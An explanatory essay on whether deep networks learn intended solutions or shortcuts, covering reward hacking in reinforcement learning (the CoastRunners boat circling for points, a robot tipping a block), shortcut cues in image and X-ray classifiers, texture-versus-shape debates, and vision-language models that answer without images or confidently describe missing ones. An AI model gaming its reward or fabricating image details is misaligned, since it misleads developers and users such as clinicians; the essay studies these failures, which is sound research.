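# Do deep networks learn genuine solutions, or shortcuts that satisfy the training signal?

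## How networks are trained, and how a score can part from the task

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples or from trial and error, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its developers choose a score that measures success, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network to improve that score. A network that scores well may have learned the task its developers had in mind, or it may have learned some other way of earning the same score. Since the mid-2010s, researchers and philosophers have argued over how often networks learn something other than the intended task, what this shows about these systems, and whether people are any different.

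An example often cited in that argument is a boat race that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI had trained an agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, to play CoastRunners, a video game in which people race motorboats round a course. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The trained agent instead steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, timing the turn to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Clark and Amodei did not report how many people or games lie behind that average, so the figure is rough, but they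 stated clearly that circling scored more than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

The game score was the agent's *training signal*, the number it was trained to improve. The *intended task* was to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats if possible. The score was a *proxy* for this task, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted. Clark and Amodei considered the problem general, because it is often hard or infeasible to specify exactly what an agent should do, so developers use what they called "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

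### Weights, losses and rewards

A network consists of layers of simple units, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each unit takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each one by a number called a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. For example, a network that recognizes handwritten digits takes in a photograph as a grid of brightness values and outputs ten numbers, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The weights typically start random, and training changes them.

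In *supervised learning* the developers have the right answer for every training example. They define a *loss*, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. A common choice for digits is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the picture shows a 7 and the network gives "7" a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3; at a probability of 0.9 it falls to about 0.1. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

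new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in that weight)

After repeating this over enough examples, the network usually becomes good at reading digits. But the loss depends only on the network's answers, so two quite different rules that give the same answers on every training picture have the same loss.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a network without giving it the right answers. An agent acts, its surroundings change, and a function written by the developers returns a *reward*. The network's *policy* maps each situation to an action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, usually counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. In the simplest methods, the agent tries different actions, and training makes an action more likely if more reward than usual followed it. Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher who used these methods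 daily, pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018) that under the broadest kind of reinforcement learning, anything that yields reward counts as good, even when the reward "isn't coming for the right reasons".

Irpan sketched an alternative reward for the boat race that gives one point for finishing under a given time and zero otherwise. This is a *sparse* reward. An untrained agent steering at random will almost never finish, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often use a *shaped* reward, which gives points along the way. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, explained that the targets in the boat race worked as a shaping reward and changed the best available policy from racing to going in circles.

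DeepMind also said that the bonus must be "potential-based" to ensure that shaping cannot do this. Suppose every position *s* on the course has a value Φ(*s*), such as its closeness to the finish, and a move from *s* to *s*′ earns a bonus of γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where γ is the discount on later rewards. If γ is 1, a boat that goes round in a circle collects a total bonus of zero, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. But hitting a CoastRunners target gives points again every time the target reappears, so each lap adds to the score.

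Irpan's essay describes a similar, smaller case in which researchers wanted a robot arm to pick up a red Lego block and stack it on a blue one. For the lifting stage, they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. In some runs, the policy tipped the block over, which raised the bottom face without lifting the block.

Irpan treated his best-known example, HalfCheetah, differently. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that can move only forwards or backwards. It is rewarded for speed, with the goal that it learns to run, but in one training run it learned to move along on its back. He guesses that random movements made the robot fall forward, which earned more reward than standing still, so falling forward became a habit. In his account, a burst of force then produced a backflip, which earned slightly more reward, and once the robot was reliably landing on its back, pushing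 itself along was easier to learn than getting up and running.

Researchers call this a poor *local optimum*, a behaviour that small changes do not improve, although a very different behaviour would do better. The boat earned more reward by circling than by racing, whereas the cheetah's reward was good enough, according to Irpan, but the search got stuck. He used "reward hacking" only for clever solutions that earn more reward than the one the designer intended, and he thought these were much less common than poor local optima.

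### How language models get their training signals

Chatbots go through both kinds of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual sequence, which begins with *pre-training*. Developers feed a network a huge amount of text for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the standard set-up, the network predicts the next piece of text from what came before, and the loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is whatever comes next in it.

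Few people want a text predictor for its own sake, though. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), at Apple, describe pre-training loss as a proxy metric. They found that, for a fixed ratio of training text to model size, a simple formula relating accuracy to the training budget fits the results on several popular tests, and they disagree with the long-held view among researchers that performance on particular tasks can't be predicted reliably. So the score on a task can be quite predictable even when nobody trained for it directly.

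*Post-training* follows pre-training and adapts the model to particular uses, often by reinforcement learning. One form uses human feedback. People rate or compare the model's answers, a second network typically learns to predict those judgements, and its predictions become the reward. Another form uses *verifiable rewards*, which come from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one or whether a piece of code passes its unit tests (short programs that run the code and compare the results with the expected ones).

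Each of these rewards is a proxy too. A rating records what a person approved of when reading the answer. A check on the final answer to a mathematics problem gives the same reward whether the reasoning was sound or the answer was a lucky guess. Irpan describes an early case from 2017, in which researchers at Salesforce trained a summarising network directly on ROUGE, an automatic score for how much a summary overlaps with one a person wrote. The network scored highest of the models they compared, but its summary of a report on a racing driver broke down into fragments such as "In 11 races", and Salesforce chose a different model.

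When Irpan wrote, he could find hardly any products that relied on deep reinforcement learning, but that has changed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in ability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power when they are used, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pre-training.

### Two kinds of test

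How much we can learn from a good score depends on where the test examples come from. Suppose a pupil practises subtraction from a workbook in which no problem requires borrowing, such as 58 − 23 or 79 − 41. The pupil can get every answer right either by subtracting properly or by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, regardless of which is on top. Both methods would also get full marks on a new page from the same workbook. Such a page is an *i.i.d. test* (short for "independent and identically distributed"), meaning that its examples are new but come from the same source as the practice ones.

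If the pupil now has to solve 52 − 27, proper subtraction gives 25, but the digit-by-digit method gives 35. This is an *out-of-distribution* (o.o.d.) test because the problem differs systematically from everything in the workbook.

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, reports an experiment from 1997 that has the same structure. He trained small networks to return whatever binary number he gave them, using only even numbers for training. The networks handled some even numbers they had never seen, which is the i.i.d. test, but failed on every odd number. Given 15 (1111 in binary), for example, a network would return 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so a network that copies the earlier digits and always ends with 0 makes no mistakes on the training set, but it turns 15 into 14. Adding more units or layers did not help. These networks were tiny by later standards,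 but Marcus thought the systems of 2018 also did well close to their training data and broke down further out.

It is harder to say what counts as out of distribution for language models, because their training text covers so much. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) examines this question for the standard tests of language models, and cites earlier work in which accuracy was higher when a test's vocabulary appeared more often in the training text. A test that looks new to the people who wrote it may therefore be similar to text the model was trained on.

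### The charge against deep learning

The critics made their case between 2016 and 2018, mostly with examples from video games. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) distinguished two approaches to intelligence. In pattern recognition, a learner looks for features associated with a label or a high reward. In model-building, a learner works out how the world produces what the learner sees, and can then use that model for purposes that never came up in training. They classed human thought as model-building and most deep networks of the time as pattern recognition.

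Lake and colleagues' main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops between drifting ice floes to build an igloo. The Deep Q-Network, or DQN, trained on the equivalent of 924 hours of play, but it reached less than 10 percent of the score of a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Later versions reached 83 and then 96 percent, so Lake and colleagues based their argument on other differences between the network and a person. Frostbite awards points for each useful floe, so the network gets its sub-goals one at a time, whereas a person can work out that the aim is to build an igloo. A person who has learned the game can also switch at once to a new aim, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by just a little. The network would need retraining for each of these, and they expected that recolouring the objects would be enough to ruin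 its play.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people come to a new game with years of experience, while the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said the objection restated their own point.

Marcus criticised how people described such systems. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a widely circulated video credited DeepMind's program with realising that the best technique is to dig a tunnel through the wall. "But the system has learned no such thing", Marcus replied. In his view it had learned what to do in particular, heavily practised situations, and had no concept of a wall or a tunnel. His evidence was an out-of-distribution test by researchers at the company Vicarious. They made small changes to the game, such as moving the paddle to a different height or adding a wall in the middle of the screen,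 and a more efficient successor to DeepMind's program failed.

Irpan wrote that the reward has to capture exactly what the designer wants, because the agent has nothing else to go on. Even with a good reward, a policy may fit the quirks of the one environment it trained in. He and his colleagues had trained a player for a simple two-person game against an opponent that always made the best move. The player did well against that opponent but worse against one that made mistakes. Irpan still believed deep reinforcement learning could work.

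In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) separately answers four popular criticisms of deep learning. Critics say that networks need too much data, that specially constructed inputs fool them, that their workings are too hard to interpret, and that networks trained by reinforcement reward-hack instead of learning real solutions. In Buckner's account of the last criticism, the networks raise their reward "without any real understanding" of the problem. He illustrates it with both the boat and the HalfCheetah, although Irpan had attributed the HalfCheetah's behavior to a search that got stuck. Buckner treats whether learned strategies can transfer to radically different tasks as an open empirical question and sets it aside.

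The reward-hacking charge combines the claim that a network earned its score in an unintended way with the claim that it doesn't understand the task, but either can be true without the other. An agent could in principle understand what a boat race is and still circle in the lagoon because circling earns more points. The Breakout program played for points as its designers intended, yet Marcus denied that it understood anything. Lake and colleagues wrote before OpenAI published the boat race, and Marcus does not mention it. They questioned whether a network that earns its score in the expected way has grasped the game. Buckner addresses the boat race directly, replying that people are notorious reward-hackers too when someone puts them in a badly designed environment.

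## Shortcuts: rules that pass the usual test and fail outside it

The pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger has learned a *shortcut*, a term Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues use in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They argued that shortcuts explain many failures that researchers had studied separately, such as image classifiers that fail when the background changes and hiring software that prefers men.

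### Four kinds of rule

Geirhos and colleagues start from all the rules a network could follow and narrow them down. Most of these rules fail even on the training examples. Of the rest, only some also pass an i.i.d. test, and fewer still pass an o.o.d. test as well. The intended solution is in this last group. A shortcut passes the i.i.d. test but fails the o.o.d. test.

They illustrate this with a small network that they trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The network could therefore get every picture right by looking at the shape, by counting white pixels, or by checking where the object was. (A rule such as "answer 'star' if there is any white pixel" fails even on the training pictures, since moons have white pixels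 too.)

New pictures made in the same way can't show which of these rules the network has learned, because all three give the same answers. So the researchers moved the stars and moons to other positions, and the network's accuracy fell to that of random guessing because it had learned location. Varying the sizes instead would have revealed a network that counted pixels.

Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the correct rule. Geirhos and colleagues admit that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". If the designers had wanted a program to report an object's location, location would have been the right rule to learn and shape the shortcut. The network's design also affects which rule it learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a *convolutional* network, which scans an image with the same small filters at every position, could not have used location here.

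A shortcut differs from *overfitting*, where a network fits peculiarities of its training examples, for instance by memorising which pictures are stars. An overfitted network does badly on new pictures from the same source, so an i.i.d. test reveals the problem. More training data of the same kind usually helps against overfitting, but even with a million more pictures, a network could still learn the location rule if the stars stayed in the same corners. Geirhos and colleagues found that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

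Errors caused by a shortcut also differ from random errors, because someone who knows the shortcut can predict which pictures the network will get wrong and make more of them. The network may be very confident in these wrong answers. Geirhos and colleagues show an abstract pattern of curves and lines that standard networks label "guitar" with high certainty. Whatever rule the networks learned carries over to new images, but not to the ones their designers intended.

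### The pneumonia classifier

Beyond toy examples like the stars and moons, the case researchers cite most often comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of the X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2 percent at the NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana. The team trained a convolutional network on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays together and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing.

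They measured performance by the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospital systems it was trained on, and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The 95 percent confidence interval for Indiana is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

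A much simpler rule, which ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gets an AUC of 0.861 on the first of these tests. To use this rule, a network has to recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to do this, and it correctly identified the hospital for 99.95 percent of the NIH test images and 99.98 percent of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most parts of the image were enough on their own.

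The second network shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. Zech and colleagues got better evidence by controlling the pneumonia rates. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, always with 5 percent pneumonia overall. When both systems had the same rate, a network trained on the group scored 0.739 on familiar hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9 percent and the NIH 0.1 percent, the score on familiar hospitals rose to 0.899, while the Indiana score was 0.641. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on familiar hospitals, but the gain didn't carry over to Indiana.

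Every score comes from X-rays that the networks had not seen in training, so this isn't overfitting. The results of Zech and colleagues also show that the pooled network had learned something that ranks patients within one hospital. It scored 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone, where knowing the hospital is no help, and 0.733 among NIH patients alone. Its 0.815 in Indiana is no worse than either. The 0.931 was so high mainly because that test mixed two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates. Popular accounts of the case therefore go too far. Geirhos and colleagues write that the classifier made its predictions without learning much about pneumonia, and three of the same researchers write in *Shortcuts*, a magazine article in The Gradient, that the network "only looked at token types".

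It may also have learned a shortcut within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network correctly identified the department for every test image. Pneumonia was more common among ward patients (41.1 percent) than emergency patients (32.8 percent).

Zech and colleagues also describe a shortcut that testing at a new hospital would not reveal. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would then do well at any hospital that uses chest tubes, but miss newly arrived patients, who don't have a tube yet and most need the diagnosis. An o.o.d. test catches a shortcut only if the correlation that the shortcut depends on is absent from the test data.

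### Testing one cue at a time

Moving a network to another hospital changes the patients, the scanners and the labels at once, so researchers change one thing on purpose to find out which cue the network uses.

The simplest way to expose a shortcut is to change the background. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognised cows on grass but got them wrong on a beach, and a network that could label a green hillside with no animals as a "herd of grazing sheep". People also recognise objects faster where they expect them, but they cope far better than these networks when the usual surroundings are missing.

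A *cue-conflict* test makes two cues point to different answers and records which one the network follows. An *input-removal* test removes the information that the answer is supposed to depend on. If the network still does well, its original score isn't evidence that it uses that information.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend out-of-distribution tests that differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined correct answer, and are hard for most current networks. The last condition is useful for finding weaknesses, but it means researchers pick tests that networks fail, so we can't infer much about how common shortcuts are from a high failure rate on them.

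### Texture or shape?

The best-known cue-conflict test led to a claim that researchers repeated for years and now dispute. Many had assumed that convolutional networks recognise a car by combining edges into wheels and windows, and those into a car. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, suspected that the networks relied on surface texture instead. They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images in which the two cues disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed these to people and to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their score leaves out all answers that match neither cue:

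shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9 percent. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scored 22.1 percent, so it usually called the cat an elephant.

The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. After training on these pictures, the same network design had a shape bias of 81 percent, so the design itself hadn't forced the network to rely on texture. They also tested a network that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, its top five predictions included the right category 70 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent when they trained and tested it on the repainted ones. So a network can do fairly well on ImageNet using only small patches of each picture, although this doesn't prove that ResNet-50 works that way.

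Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object to how the 2018 study made and used its images in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). The repainting spreads elephant skin over the background as well as the cat, which gives texture an advantage. It also carries over colours and pieces of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

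The background seems to matter. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version of the test with the texture removed from the background. Changing the pictures this way raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images raised that of other networks.

Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one feature at a time instead of putting features in conflict. They cut pictures into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to destroy the overall shape, or used a 6-by-6 grid to destroy local shapes as well. They used a smoothing filter to reduce texture while keeping most edges, and converted pictures to greyscale to remove colour. They showed the altered pictures to 20 people and a range of networks, and divided their accuracy on these pictures by their accuracy on the originals.

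| Percent of original accuracy kept | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The 6-by-6 shuffle column is the most informative because the shuffle leaves nearly all the texture in the picture. A network that mainly counted patches of texture should have kept most of its accuracy, but ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies on local shape (the parts of an object and their contours) and not mainly on texture.

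I would be more cautious about comparing the columns with each other, because the treatments were not equally harsh.

Burgert and colleagues measured that, at nearly the same settings, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds sharp edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons other than the loss of shape. The researchers acknowledge that their methods only reduce a feature and can introduce artefacts.

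In their results, people and the older network still differed, since people kept three quarters of their accuracy on the shuffled pictures. But the gap shrinks a lot with a modern training recipe and almost disappears for CLIP, which learned by matching images with their captions. Which cue matters also depends on the kind of image. Networks that Burgert and colleagues trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture.

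Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the shape-bias score because a network that recognises 8 percent of the shapes and 2 percent of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 percent. The images used for the score are also hard to read. When 88 people tried to name the textures in them, they often disagreed. Kim and colleagues built a new set of 6,000 images that each show either a clear shape or a clear texture, and measured how highly a network ranks the right answer. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the old images, where 0.5 means no preference.

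They think Burgert and colleagues also rely too much on ratios and don't fully account for fine texture. But their own test shows each cue separately, so it measures how well a network can use shape or texture alone, not which one it follows when the two disagree. A network that can use both might still follow texture.

Most evidence suggests that newer networks prefer shape to texture. Kim and colleagues found this preference in every version they tested of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, and DINOv2. Because DINOv2 learned from images without captions, the result suggests that networks can develop the preference without them. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language guidance during training shifts networks from texture towards shape, though it used a cue-conflict test much like the disputed one. The broad claim that convolutional networks are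 biased towards texture has not held up well, but the 2018 study was right that changing the training data can change which cue a network uses.

### Answering without the image

*Vision-language models*, which include most current chatbots, take in both pictures and text. This may let them take a new shortcut, answering a question about a picture from the wording alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures from six widely used tests and gave the questions to four leading models from 2025. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of the accuracy they had with the pictures.

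That figure is a ratio, and it doesn't subtract what a model would get by guessing. On a medical test called MedXpertQA-MM, for example, GPT-5.1 answered 44 percent of questions correctly without images (877 of 2,000) and 65.5 percent with them. The questions have five options, so random guessing would get about 20 percent. Without images, GPT-5.1 kept two thirds of its accuracy but only about half of its lead over guessing, which is still a lot for a test meant to measure how well a model reads medical images.

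Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the training questions from ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models they compared, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The held-out questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so this was an i.i.d. test. Since a model can do this well without the X-rays, a high score on the test doesn't show that a model can read them. The result doesn't show that the leading models ignore images, and Asadi and colleagues explicitly don't claim that.

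In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 *New England Journal of Medicine* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The text was often just "What is the diagnosis?" with five options. GPT-5 got 66.3 percent right with the image and 37.7 percent without it. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, its score without the image fell to 20 percent, which is chance. So the original options had given it some information about the answer. It may also have seen some of the questions in training, since many are available online.

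In another experiment, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3 to 51.7 percent. They interpret the drop as a sign that models rely on brittle associations between images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. But the two scores also show that GPT-5 used the images, because they add up to 135 percent. A model that ignored the images would give the same answers before and after the swap, and since the correct answer changed each time, its scores could add up to at most 100 percent.

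Larger comparisons confirm that leading models use images, though how much they use them depends on the questions. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models the same questions from Japanese licensing exams with and without their images. Removing the images lowered the commercial models' scores by only 5.7 percentage points on the physicians' exam but by 39.8 points on the public health nurses' exam. Models specialised for medicine gained little from the images, and many of their correct answers stayed correct without them. *MedRealMM* (2026), which uses real online consultations from China, found that patients' images raised the scores of leading models by 14 to 20 points.

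A model that can use images may still answer questions about an image that is missing. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models 200 questions about pictures they hadn't attached, such as what type of fracture is visible in an X-ray. On average, the models confidently described details of the nonexistent picture more than 60 percent of the time. This would be dangerous if an upload failed in a hospital, because the answer looks like one based on a real image.

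Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show why the training loss does little to prevent this. Compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference in their average loss is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here Q is the question, V is the image, A is the answer, and H measures how uncertain the answer remains given the variables after the bar. The difference is therefore how much information about the answer the image adds to the question. Suppose the image always determines the answer to a yes-or-no question. A model that ignores the image has an average loss of 0.69 if both answers are equally common, but only 0.33 if nine out of ten answers are "no". A model that uses the image has a loss of zero in both cases. If the training data never include a missing or mismatched image,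 the loss doesn't depend on what the model does with one.

Ahmed and colleagues therefore added such cases to the training data. They first taught the models to match questions with the right images. They then showed each question with its proper image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind, and trained the models to decline in the last three cases. Across ten base models, the rate of unsupported answers when the image was blank or wrong fell from between 45 and 88 percent to between 3 and 18 percent. The remaining errors were mostly on wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray, where the model has to check the details. The training also led one model to wrongly decline questions that had the right image, at rates between 3.5 and 25 percent across four training runs.

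The main test used the same kinds of blank and wrong images as the training, so a model could have passed it by learning to spot those cases. But the models also improved on MMStar, a test they had not trained on. There the rate fell from 38 to 5 percent, and accuracy on ordinary questions changed by no more than a point.

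## Why training settles on one rule rather than another

The network that told stars from moons by location could have done equally well in training by using shape, so its training loss can't explain why it learned the location rule. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could produce many different networks that do equally well on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

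They distinguish this from cases where using the shortcut improves the score on the training data. With Zech's pooled X-rays, for example, a network had to recognise the hospital to get the best possible score. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. In cases like these, training a second network the same way should reproduce the fault. If different rules fit the data equally well, the second network may have a different fault.

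"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" compares networks whose training differed only in arbitrary settings such as the random seed, which determines the starting weights. It uses "stress tests", each of which checks one requirement, such as whether a network copes with noisy images. In every application studied, from image recognition to predictions from health records, networks with matching scores on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data got different results on the stress tests.

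When several rules fit the training data equally well, the one a network learns depends on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of its design and training to favour some rules over others. This bias can be very consistent. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made pictures of simple objects in which colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so any one of them gave the right label. They trained three quite different kinds of network, with ten random starts each, then tested them on pictures in which the cues no longer changed together. All three kinds relied overwhelmingly on colour. When the researchers removed colour, the networks relied on size instead.

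Scimeca and colleagues also found that many more settings of the weights produce a colour rule than an orientation rule, so training from a random start is more likely to end at a colour rule. This may explain why the seed had little effect in their experiments but a large effect in those of D'Amour and colleagues. Colour is far easier for a network to use than orientation, but when two rules are about equally easy, a small difference in the starting weights could decide which one it learns.

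### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature. Its *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the label, measured as the probability that the feature alone gives the right answer. Its *availability* is how easily the network can extract it from the input. A highly available feature influences a network more than its predictivity justifies.

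To vary a feature's availability separately from how well it predicts the label, the researchers generated artificial data from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a potential shortcut. The core feature gave the right label 90 percent of the time, and the shortcut did so at most that often. They turned each number into a pattern across 100 inputs and added the patterns together. Multiplying the shortcut's pattern by a larger factor made it more available without changing how well it predicted the label. They also made a feature less available by passing it through extra random layers, which a network has to undo to recover the feature.

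The shortcut was correlated with the core feature, so even an ideal classifier would use it somewhat. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than an ideal classifier would. When both features were right 90 percent of the time, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. For example, networks were biased towards a shortcut that was right 85 percent of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature, and this bias grew with the number of layers.

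Purely linear networks, which only add up weighted inputs, had hardly any such bias. It appeared as soon as the researchers added one layer of nonlinear units, such as ReLUs, which output zero for any negative input. In a mathematical analysis of very wide networks with one ReLU layer, they found that the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

availability × distance between the two classes' averages on that feature

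The second factor is larger for more predictive features. By this formula, a feature that is right 60 percent of the time needs about five times the amplification to match one that is right 90 percent of the time. The analysis relies on several approximations, so the exact figure may not hold for real networks.

They found the same pattern in pictures. When they drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, a standard image network favoured the circle if it was larger, even when the square's colour was more reliable. They also used Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs in which networks must tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background usually matches the bird. Networks relied on the background more than its accuracy as a predictor justified, and relied on it less when the researchers removed its colour or patches of it.

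### A worked example with two features

A calculation with two features shows how a network can start with a shortcut and later give it up. Suppose the label *y* is either +1 or −1. The core feature equals *y* and is always right. The shortcut equals 10*y* in 90 percent of the training examples and −10*y* in the other 10 percent. A linear classifier computes

output = (core weight × core feature) + (shortcut weight × shortcut feature)

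and answers +1 if the output is positive. Training uses the logistic loss, the two-label version of the loss for handwritten digits.

With both weights at zero, the classifier gives each label a probability of one half. The first step of training changes each weight by

step size × ½ × average of (label × feature)

The average is 1 for the core feature and 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 for the shortcut. If the step size is η, the core weight becomes 0.5η and the shortcut weight 4η. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, and the shortcut is ten times as large as the core feature, so it contributes 40η to the output, compared with 0.5η for the core feature. The shortcut's contribution is 80 times as large because its size increases both its weight and the value that weight multiplies, which outweighs a modest difference in reliability.

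If training stopped here, the classifier would follow the shortcut on every example and get 90 percent right. If it continues with a step size of 0.01, the shortcut's contribution levels off near 2.2 after a few dozen steps. The classifier then gives the right label a probability of about 0.9 when the features agree and 0.1 when they disagree. Examples where they disagree are nine times rarer, but each has nine times the effect on the weights, so the two kinds of example cancel out in their effect on the shortcut weight. Both kinds still increase the core weight. After about 1,000 steps, the core feature contributes more than the shortcut, and the classifier gets every example right.

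Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where this process ends. If a linear classifier can get every training example right, training with this loss moves it towards the *maximum-margin* solution, the dividing line that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. An equivalent definition is the smallest set of weights for which label × output is at least 1 on every example. For the two kinds of training example, this requires

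core weight + 10 × shortcut weight ≥ 1

core weight − 10 × shortcut weight ≥ 1

The smallest weights that satisfy both are 1 for the core feature and 0 for the shortcut, so the maximum-margin solution drops the shortcut. Soudry and colleagues also showed that training approaches this solution very slowly. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the weights grow without limit and only their direction settles. In the example, the shortcut's contribution approaches about 1.1 instead of returning to zero, while the core feature's contribution keeps growing.

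Without the 10 percent of disagreements, only the first of the two conditions remains. The smallest weights that satisfy it are 1/101 for the core feature and 10/101 for the shortcut, so the shortcut supplies 99 percent of the output. Longer training doesn't help, because the two weights stay in this ratio from the first step onwards. The classifier scores perfectly on its training data and on any i.i.d. test, but it misclassifies every example where the features disagree.

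Hermann and colleagues' result for linear networks does not conflict with the first step of this calculation, because they measured bias after training. Their two classes overlapped, so no line could separate them perfectly. On such data, a linear classifier trained to its lowest loss makes the same decisions however large the shortcut is, because a larger shortcut gets a proportionally smaller weight.

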